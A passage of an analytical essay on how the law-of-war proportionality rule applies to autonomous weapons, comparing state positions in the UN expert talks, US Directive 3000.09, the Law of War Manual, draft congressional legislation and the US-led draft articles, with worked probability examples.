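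The argument is much weaker against a casualty threshold that a commander sets for one target, because the commander has already done the weighing. It applies again if an army uses the same figure for every target in a campaign. It largely does not apply to operating limits, because the weapon does no weighing.

### Human agency, however good the machine

Pakistan's claim would apply even if machines made no mistakes. Egypt separates its objection from the question of machine error even more clearly. It accepts for the sake of argument that an algorithm might determine what is legal, and still wants fully autonomous weapons banned. Since proportionality is a legal rule, Egypt's objection would still apply if software were shown to apply that rule perfectly.

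Those who hold this view usually appeal to responsibility. Austria told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the rules of IHL are addressed to people, and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines or algorithms. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V*, delivered to the GGE in March 2026, likewise maintains that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Docherty argued in 2019 that commanders are liable for crimes they knew or should have known a subordinate would commit and failed to prevent or punish, but that it would be legally difficult, and unfair, to hold them liable for what a machine did unforeseeably and outside their control.

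Docherty's argument works well for unforeseeable behaviour, but machine assessment need not be unforeseeable in the relevant sense. Suppose testers found that a munition's software wrongly approved one strike in a hundred. A commander who used it anyway could fairly be held responsible, much as one who relied on an informant with a poor record would be. The remaining objection is the moral claim that a human being ought to weigh human lives. Someone who thinks the rule exists to spare civilians will instead prefer whichever method spares more of them, and better test results cannot settle this disagreement.

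The agency argument rules out machine assessment, at least where the machine's answer replaces a person's, but it allows operating limits because a person can judge the attack before activating the weapon. That person may even judge better than someone who approves each strike. An officer who studies the strip of land for an hour before launch exercises more agency than one who clears twenty alerts in a minute. Palestine, worried about a loophole, uses the term "nominal human input" for a human action that does not materially affect the weapon's process, such as clicking to accept a target without considering what it is. On Palestine's definition, a weapon with only this kind of input still operates without human intervention. Similarly, using a casualty threshold to refer difficult strikes to a person achieves little if the person approves whatever arrives.

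Pakistan concludes more broadly that any weapon whose critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) are outside human control violates IHL. A naval defence gun such as the Phalanx performs both functions by itself once the crew has switched it on. By Pakistan's standard, the gun would violate IHL unless the crew's earlier decision to switch it on and their ability to interrupt it count as control. Pakistan appears to accept that they can, because it would permit some autonomous weapons within limits on targets, time and area, as long as a person can interrupt them.

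The Philippines, another sponsor of the draft protocol, treats these guns differently. It told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences are not lethal autonomous weapons, because they respond only to hostile aircraft and projectiles that are already approaching. That exemption depends on the weapon's defensive purpose, so it doesn't show that a person has judged the civilian harm from each interception. That harm could be severe if the system mistook an airliner for an attacker.

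### Judgement close to the strike

Human Rights Watch has argued most directly that timing matters. At a meeting on the GGE's draft text in May 2025, it said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, saying that the user has to determine at the time of a specific attack whether the civilian harm is excessive, in surroundings that are complex and change quickly. It added that preset parameters become less effective the further ahead people set them. Palestine also calls for judgement and control "at the time at which force is executed", but it says this when discussing which people an army may target.

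This argument about timing depends on the one about agency. If stale information were the only concern, machine assessment would be the best solution, because a munition's software can examine the scene a second before impact. Timing is an objection to autonomous weapons only if a person has to make the judgement. The argument is also in some tension with Docherty's 2019 list of possible elements of human control, which included enough time for deliberation, because a person who waits until the last moment has the newest information but very little time to think about it.

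Armies already accept a delay between decision and effect. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more after launch, and a mine may wait for years. In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 locates the problem in sensor processing, which determines the exact object, time and place of the strike after the human decision. A commander who launches a cruise missile at a particular bridge can judge the harm around that bridge, but the user of a loitering munition has no single target to consider, even if the delay is the same.

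Mines are a closer comparison, since the person who lays one does not choose the vehicle that sets it off. But Article 36 and Palestine both accept that mines meet the general description of an autonomous weapon, so the comparison does not weaken their position. Palestine cites the anti-vehicle mine as a cautionary example because its pressure sensor cannot tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

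The age of a judgement matters less than how quickly the facts behind it can change. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians will enter the strip the munition is searching in any ten-minute period. If the periods are independent, the chance that civilians enter within two hours is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. For a stretch of open sea with a 0.01 per cent chance per ten minutes, the two-hour figure is about 0.1 per cent. A two-hour-old judgement about the sea is therefore more reliable than a ten-minute-old judgement about the strip.

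Austria's 2023 formulation fits this better than a rule based only on time. Austria wants the people who authorise a weapon to be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate it if it would otherwise leave the context for which they made their legal judgements. Those judgements would then remain valid while their assumptions hold, provided that someone can tell when they no longer do.

Human Rights Watch does not set a maximum delay between the human judgement and the strike, and it agrees that absolute human control is unnecessary. Its argument is therefore strong against limits or casualty thresholds set days before a strike, or used to govern a weapon over a busy town for hours. It is much weaker against a short flight over an empty area, where a judgement made at launch can remain sound until the strike.

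### A ban and a requirement of human control

Most of these governments want both prohibitions and regulations. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) records that in August 2021, a year before the draft protocol, Chile and Mexico recommended a binding treaty with both. The later proposals also combine the two.

| Proposal | Main weapons banned | Main conditions on other weapons |
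|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2023 | Those that decide to use force without human control, or have effects that people cannot adequately predict | Only objects that are military by nature; limits on time and area; no civilians present; a person can interrupt |
| State of Palestine, 2023 | Those that target people, or that people cannot use with meaningful human control | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes; supervision; no use in cities or towns |
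| Austria, 2023 | Those whose users cannot understand, assess and limit them; those that target people in ways that violate human dignity | Continuing review of changes in how the weapon functions |
| Argentina and ten other states, 2022 | Those designed for attacks outside meaningful human control that also fail to comply with IHL | Human control throughout the weapon's life, including by remote deactivation |
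| Cuba, 2024 | Fully autonomous weapons | Regulation of semi-autonomous weapons, including drones |
| Egypt, 2024 | Fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without meaningful human control or effective verification | Regulation of other military uses of artificial intelligence |

A ban stops a government from developing or buying a weapon that nobody could control, before there is any attack to judge. The requirement of control applies later and governs how soldiers use weapons the ban does not cover.

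Pakistan, Palestine and Austria would let people use some autonomous weapons within preset limits. Palestine gives the high seas, "far from shipping lanes or fishing areas", as an example of a suitable place. In 2023 Pakistan wanted the weapons to operate only where no civilians are present, but a year later it asked only for areas without a "concentration" of civilians. Some civilians could still be present under the looser wording, so the commander would have to judge proportionality.

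Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would respect such geographical limits. In its May 2025 statement, it recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is a good reason to distrust promises about where armies will use a weapon, but a weaker objection to limits built into the weapon, if soldiers in the field cannot easily remove them.

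Argentina, one of the sponsors of the draft protocol, no longer treats a treaty as the only remedy. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions* (2024), it still wanted distinction, proportionality and human responsibility to guide any regulation, but it also told the UN Secretary-General that effective regulation should include non-binding instruments such as political declarations and codes of conduct.

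In January 2026, Human Rights Watch still wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human judgement and control. The GGE's draft by then required such judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch objected that it did not clearly prohibit these weapons. The organisation cared less about whether the ban used "meaningful human control" or the GGE's "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

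## United States doctrine: Directive 3000.09 and the Law of War Manual

The United States treats proportionality as a duty of its commanders, but its policy does not require a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. Two Defense Department documents set out this position. Directive 3000.09 governs how the armed forces develop, approve and use autonomous weapons, and the *Law of War Manual* gives the department's interpretation of the law of war.

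### Which version is in force

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in November 2012. A revised version with the same title replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest confirmed one.

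The memorandum gives little idea of what might change. It does not mention proportionality or human judgement in the use of force. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, which could shorten the approval process for weapons. But it also calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, by what they can do after activation, and includes those that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. So the loitering munition that searches a twenty-kilometre strip for any radar of a given type is autonomous, but it would be semi-autonomous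 if the commander had selected one particular radar for it to attack.

The directive requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how soldiers use it. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch can qualify, provided that its users' tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.

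The boundary can also become unclear during an operation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether drones that hunt the tanks one by one are still engaging the group the operator selected. Proportionality is also a problem, because the commander judged the civilian harm around a formation in one place, and some of the tanks may now be parked between houses.

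The directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC regards as autonomous weapons, or to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current text, software that recommends targets to a person arguably falls outside the directive, even if that person does little more than accept the recommendations.

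### Human judgment, testing and limits

The directive's central requirement is that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not specify what a person must judge, or when. A separate paragraph requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders about when its troops may use force.

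People cannot exercise much judgement over an unpredictable weapon, so the directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other relevant constraints that the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the Pentagon added area and the other constraints in 2023.

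The directive sets no maximum time or area, because the limits only have to match what the commander intends. A commander who wanted to search a whole province for a week would need a weapon that could reliably stay within that area and time. Only the separate duty to follow the law of war could rule out the search. The ICRC, by contrast, wants limits tight enough for the user to foresee every possible strike.

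Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The three officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, that the weapon can stay within its limits, that testing is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Since 2023 they must also check, before development, that the weapon's design and planned manner of use account for "risks to non-targets". This is the closest they come to considering civilian harm in the review, and it concerns the weapon's planned use in general because there is no particular attack to assess yet.

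Directive 3000.09 exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects. The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship would normally qualify. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack. The requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply to exempt weapons.

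In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver, and the 2023 version dropped that exclusion. The change may make little practical difference, because another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to have each weapon's legality reviewed.

### No human approval for each strike

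*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS article, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person decides on each engagement, which the directive does not require. It defines autonomous weapons as those that need no such decision and lays out a way to approve them. The official's statement is accurate only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop.

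Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval or a waiver before the US military fields a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but does not require the Pentagon to announce either. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of such weapons, but the text does not go that far. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

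### Where proportionality enters

The directive includes the proportionality rule without using the word "proportionality". It does so through the duty to follow the law of war, the legal reviews, and the definition of an "unintended engagement". This term covers the use of force against people or things that commanders and operators did not intend to target. It also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A munition could therefore hit the intended radar and still cause an unintended engagement if it also destroyed the apartment block next door.

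The directive's definition of unintended engagements makes excessive civilian harm a kind of failure that designers and testers must reduce. The glossary requires them to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The directive also has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no figures.

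The Pentagon thus accepts some chance that an approved weapon will cause more harm than the law would have allowed a commander to expect. Any military that uses weapons accepts such a chance, but the Pentagon manages the overall rate of bad outcomes, whereas the ICRC's test is whether each possible strike would be lawful.

A weapon's overall reliability is not enough to determine whether a particular attack is proportionate, because the risk also depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapon encounters. Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes 1 in 200 civilian vehicles for a radar, and that its errors are independent. If it flies over 3 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5 per cent. If it flies over 40, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. Someone who knows the area has to take civilian traffic into account before launch.

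The directive leaves the proportionality judgement to commanders and operators, and does not explain how to estimate civilian deaths, value a target, or compare the two. US forces have separate procedures for estimating collateral damage, but these cover only the expected harm.

### The Law of War Manual

The Pentagon first published its *Law of War Manual* in 2015 and updated it in July 2023. Section 6.5.9 states that the law of war does not specifically prohibit or restrict autonomy in weapons, and that autonomy can help armies comply with the law. Homing functions, for example, can make a strike more accurate, and a munition that destroys or deactivates itself is less dangerous to civilians afterwards.

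The manual then argues that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on people. A weapon is an object and cannot have obligations, so the law does not require it to make legal determinations, even if one could describe its software as making factual determinations, such as whether something matches a target. The person using the weapon must refrain from using it when the expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

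That person must also take feasible precautions, and the manual states that this duty may matter more when a weapon's autonomous functions are more sophisticated. The manual's examples are monitoring the weapon while it operates and building or programming it to deactivate itself after a certain time.

The ICRC starts from the same premise, that the law binds people, but reaches the much stricter conclusion that a person must be able to foresee and judge every possible strike. Under the manual, a weapon can be lawful without being able to judge anything. These conclusions are compatible, because the weapon doesn't have to make the judgments required of its user. The Pentagon and the ICRC disagree mainly about how much the user has to know.

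The manual's argument is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful because software cannot apply the proportionality rule, since a rifle cannot apply it either. But a rifleman usually sees the target, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, and the argument does not show that such a user can soundly estimate the harm. The manual forbids using the weapon where the expected harm is excessive, but it is less clear about a commander who has too little information to do more than guess at the harm. The duty to take feasible precautions would probably require that commander to find out more, but the section does not specify how much information is enough, or what to do if the commander cannot get more.

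### What follows for each kind of programming

Neither the directive nor section 6.5.9 of the Law of War Manual requires or expressly prohibits having a machine assess proportionality. Under the manual, this is unnecessary because the commander makes the legal determination. The commander could still take the software's behaviour into account. If a munition reliably held fire whenever people were near the target, the expected harm would be lower, and more launches would be lawful.

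Letting software carry out the whole comparison would be harder to justify. In its general discussion of proportionality, the manual states that judging what is excessive does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because the things compared are so unlike. The Department of Defense also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is a hard standard for software trained on examples to meet. These obstacles do not amount to a ban. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the determination of lawfulness to a machine process, but the American documents contain no such rule and would leave the commander responsible for relying on the machine.

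A preset casualty threshold fits easily into the directive. It can be one of the operational constraints on an engagement. A weapon that exceeds its constraints must break off the engagement or refer it to the operator, which is also what a weapon with a casualty threshold does when the expected harm is too high. But staying below the threshold would not by itself make a strike lawful, because the harm that the law permits depends on the target's military value. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement allows for this, because it lists the law of war separately from the rules of engagement, where a threshold might appear.

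The directive centres on operating limits. The commander judges the attack, and the weapon must stay within the time, area and other constraints the commander intended. The manual supplies the legal reasoning. The main weakness of this approach is that circumstances can change after launch, and the manual's two examples of precautions address this. Monitoring lets a person notice the change, and automatic deactivation limits how out of date the commander's judgement can become. Monitoring helps only where a communications link survives, and the directive does not require a link for every autonomous weapon.

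### The criticism that "appropriate" has no floor

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "unintended engagement", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the armed services committees of Congress, that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A critic could argue that the phrase permits anything, since an official can always call the level of judgment in a given weapon appropriate.

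The United States replies that the vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by US diplomats that the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a reasonable argument against setting one level for all weapons. A crew defending its ship from missiles has seconds to act and few civilians to consider, while a commander sending a munition over a town has more time and far more civilians to consider.

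However, the reply does not justify having no minimum. The Pentagon could keep a flexible standard and add, for example, that before activation a person must know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to estimate the likely civilian harm. That would still allow the ship's gun, and the munition over an empty strip. The Pentagon could answer that the duty to follow the law of war already implies this, because nobody can compare harm with advantage without some idea of the harm. That answer is fair for the use of a weapon but weaker for design and procurement, because engineers and officials need to know years in advance how much judgement the weapon must allow for.

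The senior review sets a procedural minimum, since several named officials must be satisfied before most such weapons enter service. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the coming update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Armies have strong reasons to want weapons that hit their intended targets, but this only partly protects civilians, because a munition that hit the right radar every time could still cause excessive civilian harm. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

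### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has addressed human judgement over weapons in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee finished the draft on 10 June, five days after the president's memorandum. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". On its face this is stronger than the directive's main rule, which requires only that a weapon's design *allow* people to exercise such judgement. The draft would also require weapons to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

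The draft adds some detail about what this involves:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- a way to intervene or end the operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy

The records could help investigators apply the proportionality rule after a strike because they would show what the sensors detected. They probably would not show how much military value the commander thought the target had.

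The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for data on failures and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that a separate clause would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

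The committee therefore kept the disputed phrase, and NOTUS noted that the bill does not describe what the judgement would involve. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would override the president's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That probably overstates the effect, because if "appropriate" keeps its present meaning, a person who activates a weapon and leaves it to choose its targets could still satisfy the law. The bill would, however, stop the Pentagon from abandoning the standard on its own.

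Most of the draft follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which comes somewhat closer to defining the phrase. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Secretary of Defense categorise each weapon by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to the department's personnel or to civilians. Officials could then judge whether a level is appropriate by whether it reduces those risks. This is not a proportionality test, because it considers a type of weapon rather than an attack and leaves out military advantage.

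The House of Representatives' version of the defence bill updated policies on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. In July, Representative Don Beyer proposed a separate bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". This phrase shifts the emphasis from the quality of a person's judgement to who is responsible for the result, but it keeps the word "appropriate", which critics find too loose.

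The Senate bill, S. 4784, stalled on 14 July, when a motion to end debate on taking it up received 50 of the 60 votes needed, with 46 senators against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 27 July, supporters made a new motion to take it up. Unless Congress enacts the provisions, the Pentagon can change or drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by reissuing its directive.

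## The United States in Geneva: judging risk when the weapon is activated

Directive 3000.09 leaves proportionality to commanders but does not explain how they could judge an attack without knowing what the weapon will hit. The United States has said in Geneva that a commander can assess the overall risk to civilians when activating the weapon, and may go ahead if that risk is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

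This test comes from the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the GGE. The United States and a growing group of allies later wrote a version of it into draft articles.

### Attacks and activation

Like the Law of War Manual, the 2019 paper starts from the premise that the law binds people, not machines. It adds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", not to the firing or activation of a weapon as such. One firing may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. This is clearly so when, for example, a crew switches on a missile-defence gun for an hour and no missiles arrive.

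This makes it less clear why a commander should judge proportionality when activating the weapon, as the United States goes on to suggest. The paper does not spell out the reason, but the best explanation is probably that the rule covers the decision to attack as well as the attack itself, and that activation may be the last decision a person makes before the weapon fires.

The ICRC also judges proportionality at activation, because it treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins then. Harm and advantage are therefore compared separately for every possible strike. The American wording could allow several strikes to count as one attack, with their total harm weighed against their total advantage. The United States does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

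The paper also notes that militaries carry out these duties through a chain of command, so no one person has to perform them all. One unit might deliver warnings, while a commander with authority over the necessary resources decides whether some further precaution is feasible. Everyone involved must still show "due regard" for reducing the risk to civilians, which the United States would judge by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. Since states have little experience with a new kind of weapon, the armies that used it first would largely set the standard for their own conduct.

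### Three scenarios

The United States describes three ways of using autonomy in a weapon, and only the third raises the hard question about proportionality.

In the first scenario, an operator identifies an enemy surface-to-air missile system and fires a missile at it. The missile compares the emissions it detects with a library of known signatures and guides itself to the target. The United States considers the legal analysis almost identical to that for a "dumb" weapon, because the operator is using the missile in the same way. The operator has picked the target, so someone can estimate the harm around it before launch. The operator can reasonably rely on the guidance to the degree that it performs accurately and consistently.

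In the second scenario, the machine helps an operator decide what to strike. The paper's example is a counter-battery radar, which traces incoming shells back to where they were fired. Whether the operator may rely on such a system depends partly on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator gives its output proper weight against other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. If the system rarely raises false alarms and intelligence reports point to the same threat, striking would seem reasonable. But the operator should look for more information first if false alarms are common, the surroundings contradict the system's output and there is no hurry.

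The other evidence is important because, where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, even a low error rate can mean that most alerts are false. But the United States applies these factors only to whether something is a military objective, and a system could be excellent at judging that while having no information about civilians nearby. The same factors seem to suit software that estimates civilian harm, but the paper does not apply them to such software.

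In the third scenario, a commander activates a weapon against targets that nobody yet knows of. One example is an active protection system, which automatically shoots down projectiles fired at a vehicle, a unit or a place. The commander knows there is a general risk of rocket attack but does not know of any particular incoming rocket. The other example is an anti-tank minefield laid in a mountain pass. A loitering munition that searches a strip of land for any radar of a given type also fits this scenario.

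The distinction between the first and third scenarios still matters in Geneva. In September 2026, the GGE's chair drew a similar one between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system itself selects, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

### The risk-at-activation test

For the third scenario, the United States proposes that a commander can satisfy the rule by judging that "the risk of civilian casualties from the activation of the weapon" is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The commander doesn't have to foresee each engagement.

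For example, a commander could assess the risk to civilians from the active protection system as minimal if testing had shown that it fires accurately and only at incoming projectiles, and that rounds that miss destroy themselves in flight. Warning civilian air traffic and monitoring the system would reduce the risk further. The judgement rests on facts that people can establish beforehand about the system's performance and who might be in the air.

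This is a favourable example, because a projectile in flight is plainly military and civilians are seldom close to it. A commander could reason the same way about a munition hunting radars among villages, but would need to know much more. The harm would depend on where each radar was, which good test results for recognising radars would not show. The legal test is the same in both cases, but the United States does not say how much a commander must know to apply it.

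The United States cites anti-tank mines as a precedent. Armies may lawfully lay them without intending them to explode under a specific tank, so, it argues, not knowing the specific target does not by itself make a weapon's use unlawful. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that the general rules are enough for such weapons, because states have also given mines special rules in Amended Protocol II. The United States sets those rules aside in a footnote as outside the paper's focus. A supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same precedent to argue for similar rules.

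The United States writes that further feasible precautions would still be important when an attack passes the test. It suggests warnings, in addition to the monitoring and self-deactivation mentioned in the Law of War Manual, and wants commanders to consider all three for new autonomous weapons used in a similar way to mines.

Monitoring protects civilians only if the operator can act in time. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that the control a "kill switch" provides depends on how long the operator has to intervene. An operator has almost no time to stop an active protection system from firing at a particular rocket, but can switch the system off when civilians approach. With a munition that circles for two hours, the operator may have time to stop an individual strike.

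The duty of precaution can also count in favour of autonomy. The United States suggests that a system able to pick out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than a marked minefield or an artillery barrage, in which case the law might even call for using it. The ICRC compares such systems unfavourably with a drone whose operator can hold fire. Both arguments are sound within limits, and which one applies depends on the weapons available to the commander.

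In discussing testing, the paper warns that a weapon developed to strike a selected target might cause unexpected problems if soldiers used it to find its own targets. Its error rate when striking selected targets would be a poor guide to the risk to civilians when it finds its own.

### The joint draft articles

In March 2023, the United States and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom) submitted a fuller version of this approach to the GGE in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland co-sponsored a second revision. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by a disarmament campaign, shows Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as additional sponsors in 2024. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

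The March 2023 text first prohibits states from designing autonomous weapons to carry out engagements that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, which nobody could use lawfully. Read alone, this excludes very little, since it would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm nine times out of ten. A broader provision allows states to develop autonomous weapons only if their effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. That would probably prohibit the nine-in-ten weapon too, unless its users could reliably recognise when the harm would not be excessive.

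Article 4, on proportionality in use, bars a commander from using the weapon, or authorising subordinates to use it, "when the commander has assessed that" the expected civilian harm will be excessive. Taken literally, this forbids commanders to ignore an unfavourable assessment but does not require them to make an assessment. The treaty rule is stricter because it depends on what harm an attacker should expect. The loose wording may have no legal effect, since under Article 7 the draft neither creates legal obligations nor authorises departures from existing ones, but it gives officers weaker guidance than the treaty rule does.

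The sponsors list information that commanders should consider when it is relevant and available:

- the presence of civilians and civilian objects in the area while the weapon is operating
- how many military targets the weapon could engage there in that time
- how well its autonomous functions identify, select and engage military targets
- the danger to civilians when it engages them
- how effective any precautions are
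- how its use is expected to protect friendly forces or civilians, neutralise enemy forces, or divert the enemy's resources, attention and movement

The first five are the inputs to a risk estimate. A commander could multiply the expected number of strikes on real targets by the expected harm from each, add the harm from mistaken strikes on civilians, and allow for precautions. The draft contains no such formula and no figure for how much harm is too much.

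The last item, on military advantage, is broad. It would let a commander defending a city from missiles count the protection of the city's residents, which helps with a case the ICRC's proposed restrictions handle badly. It would also let a commander count the value of making the enemy divert troops to deal with the weapon. That value is harder to estimate, and the treaty rule still requires the advantage to be concrete and direct.

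Operating limits appear twice in the draft. During development, states should consider features that limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation. Before an attack, commanders and planners must assess which precautions are feasible, and these may include changing the place or time of operation to avoid civilians. The sponsors thus treat operating limits as tools a commander chooses from, while the ICRC and several states that want a treaty would make at least some of them compulsory.

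The draft hardly addresses machine assessment. It allows combatants to rely on autonomous functions to identify, select or engage targets if they act in good faith and with due diligence. That list does not include comparing harm with advantage, which Article 4 assigns to a commander. A preset casualty threshold would fit more easily, either as a design feature that reduces the risk to civilians or as part of the rules of engagement that states should provide under the draft.

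### A worked example with four targets

Article 4 counts the harm incidental to "the use of the weapon system", which suggests one assessment for the whole period of use. To see why this matters, suppose that a loitering weapon will meet and strike four enemy radars. Each radar has a 95 per cent chance of being isolated, where the commander expects 0.1 civilian deaths, and a 5 per cent chance of standing beside housing, where the commander expects 12.

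For each radar, the expected number of deaths is (0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 12) = 0.695. For all four, it is 4 × 0.695 = 2.78. If the radars' positions are independent, the chance that at least one strike is beside housing is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent.

Judged as a whole, the operation may be proportionate, because a reasonable commander might accept 2.78 expected deaths if destroying the four radars would open the way for a major air attack. Under the ICRC's strike-by-strike test, the commander would have to consider the housing case separately, and 12 deaths for one radar may well be excessive.

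The total of 2.78 expected deaths poorly describes the likely outcome. There is an 81.5 per cent chance that all four radars are isolated, in which case the expected toll is 0.4. If any radar stands beside housing, most likely only one does, and the expected toll is then 12.3. The unlikely strikes beside housing account for 2.4 of the 2.78 expected deaths.

The calculation averages over the four strikes and over circumstances the commander doesn't know. The housing case passes mainly because of the second kind of averaging, which would happen with a single radar too. Adding the four strikes together changes little if each radar is worth the same, because the harm and the advantage both rise fourfold. It matters only if the radars are worth more together than separately.

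The American texts permit this reasoning but don't clearly require it. The 2019 paper uses the word "risk" without defining it as an average, so a commander could give extra weight to a nearly one-in-five chance of killing a dozen people. The texts also don't excuse someone who is watching the weapon, sees the housing and lets an excessive strike go ahead.

The duty of precaution may also decide the question. If the commander excludes the housing area and the weapon still finds four isolated radars, expected deaths fall to 4 × 0.1, or 0.4. If the weapon instead skips any radar beside housing, the commander gives up an average of 0.2 radars and avoids 2.4 expected deaths. A commander who knew where the housing was and could program the boundary would struggle to justify leaving it out. On these facts, the American and ICRC approaches would lead to the same order.

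The two approaches could diverge again if excluding the area put the attacker at a military disadvantage. An enemy who learned of the boundary might move all its radars next to the housing. The draft articles define feasible precautions as those that are practicable, considering both military and humanitarian factors, so a commander could argue that excluding the area was no longer feasible. The ICRC's test would still forbid each excessive strike. Under the American approach, the commander would have to redo the risk assessment, and with every radar beside housing, the expected toll would be 48. That total might make the operation as a whole excessive too.

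### Judgement, control and the treaty talks

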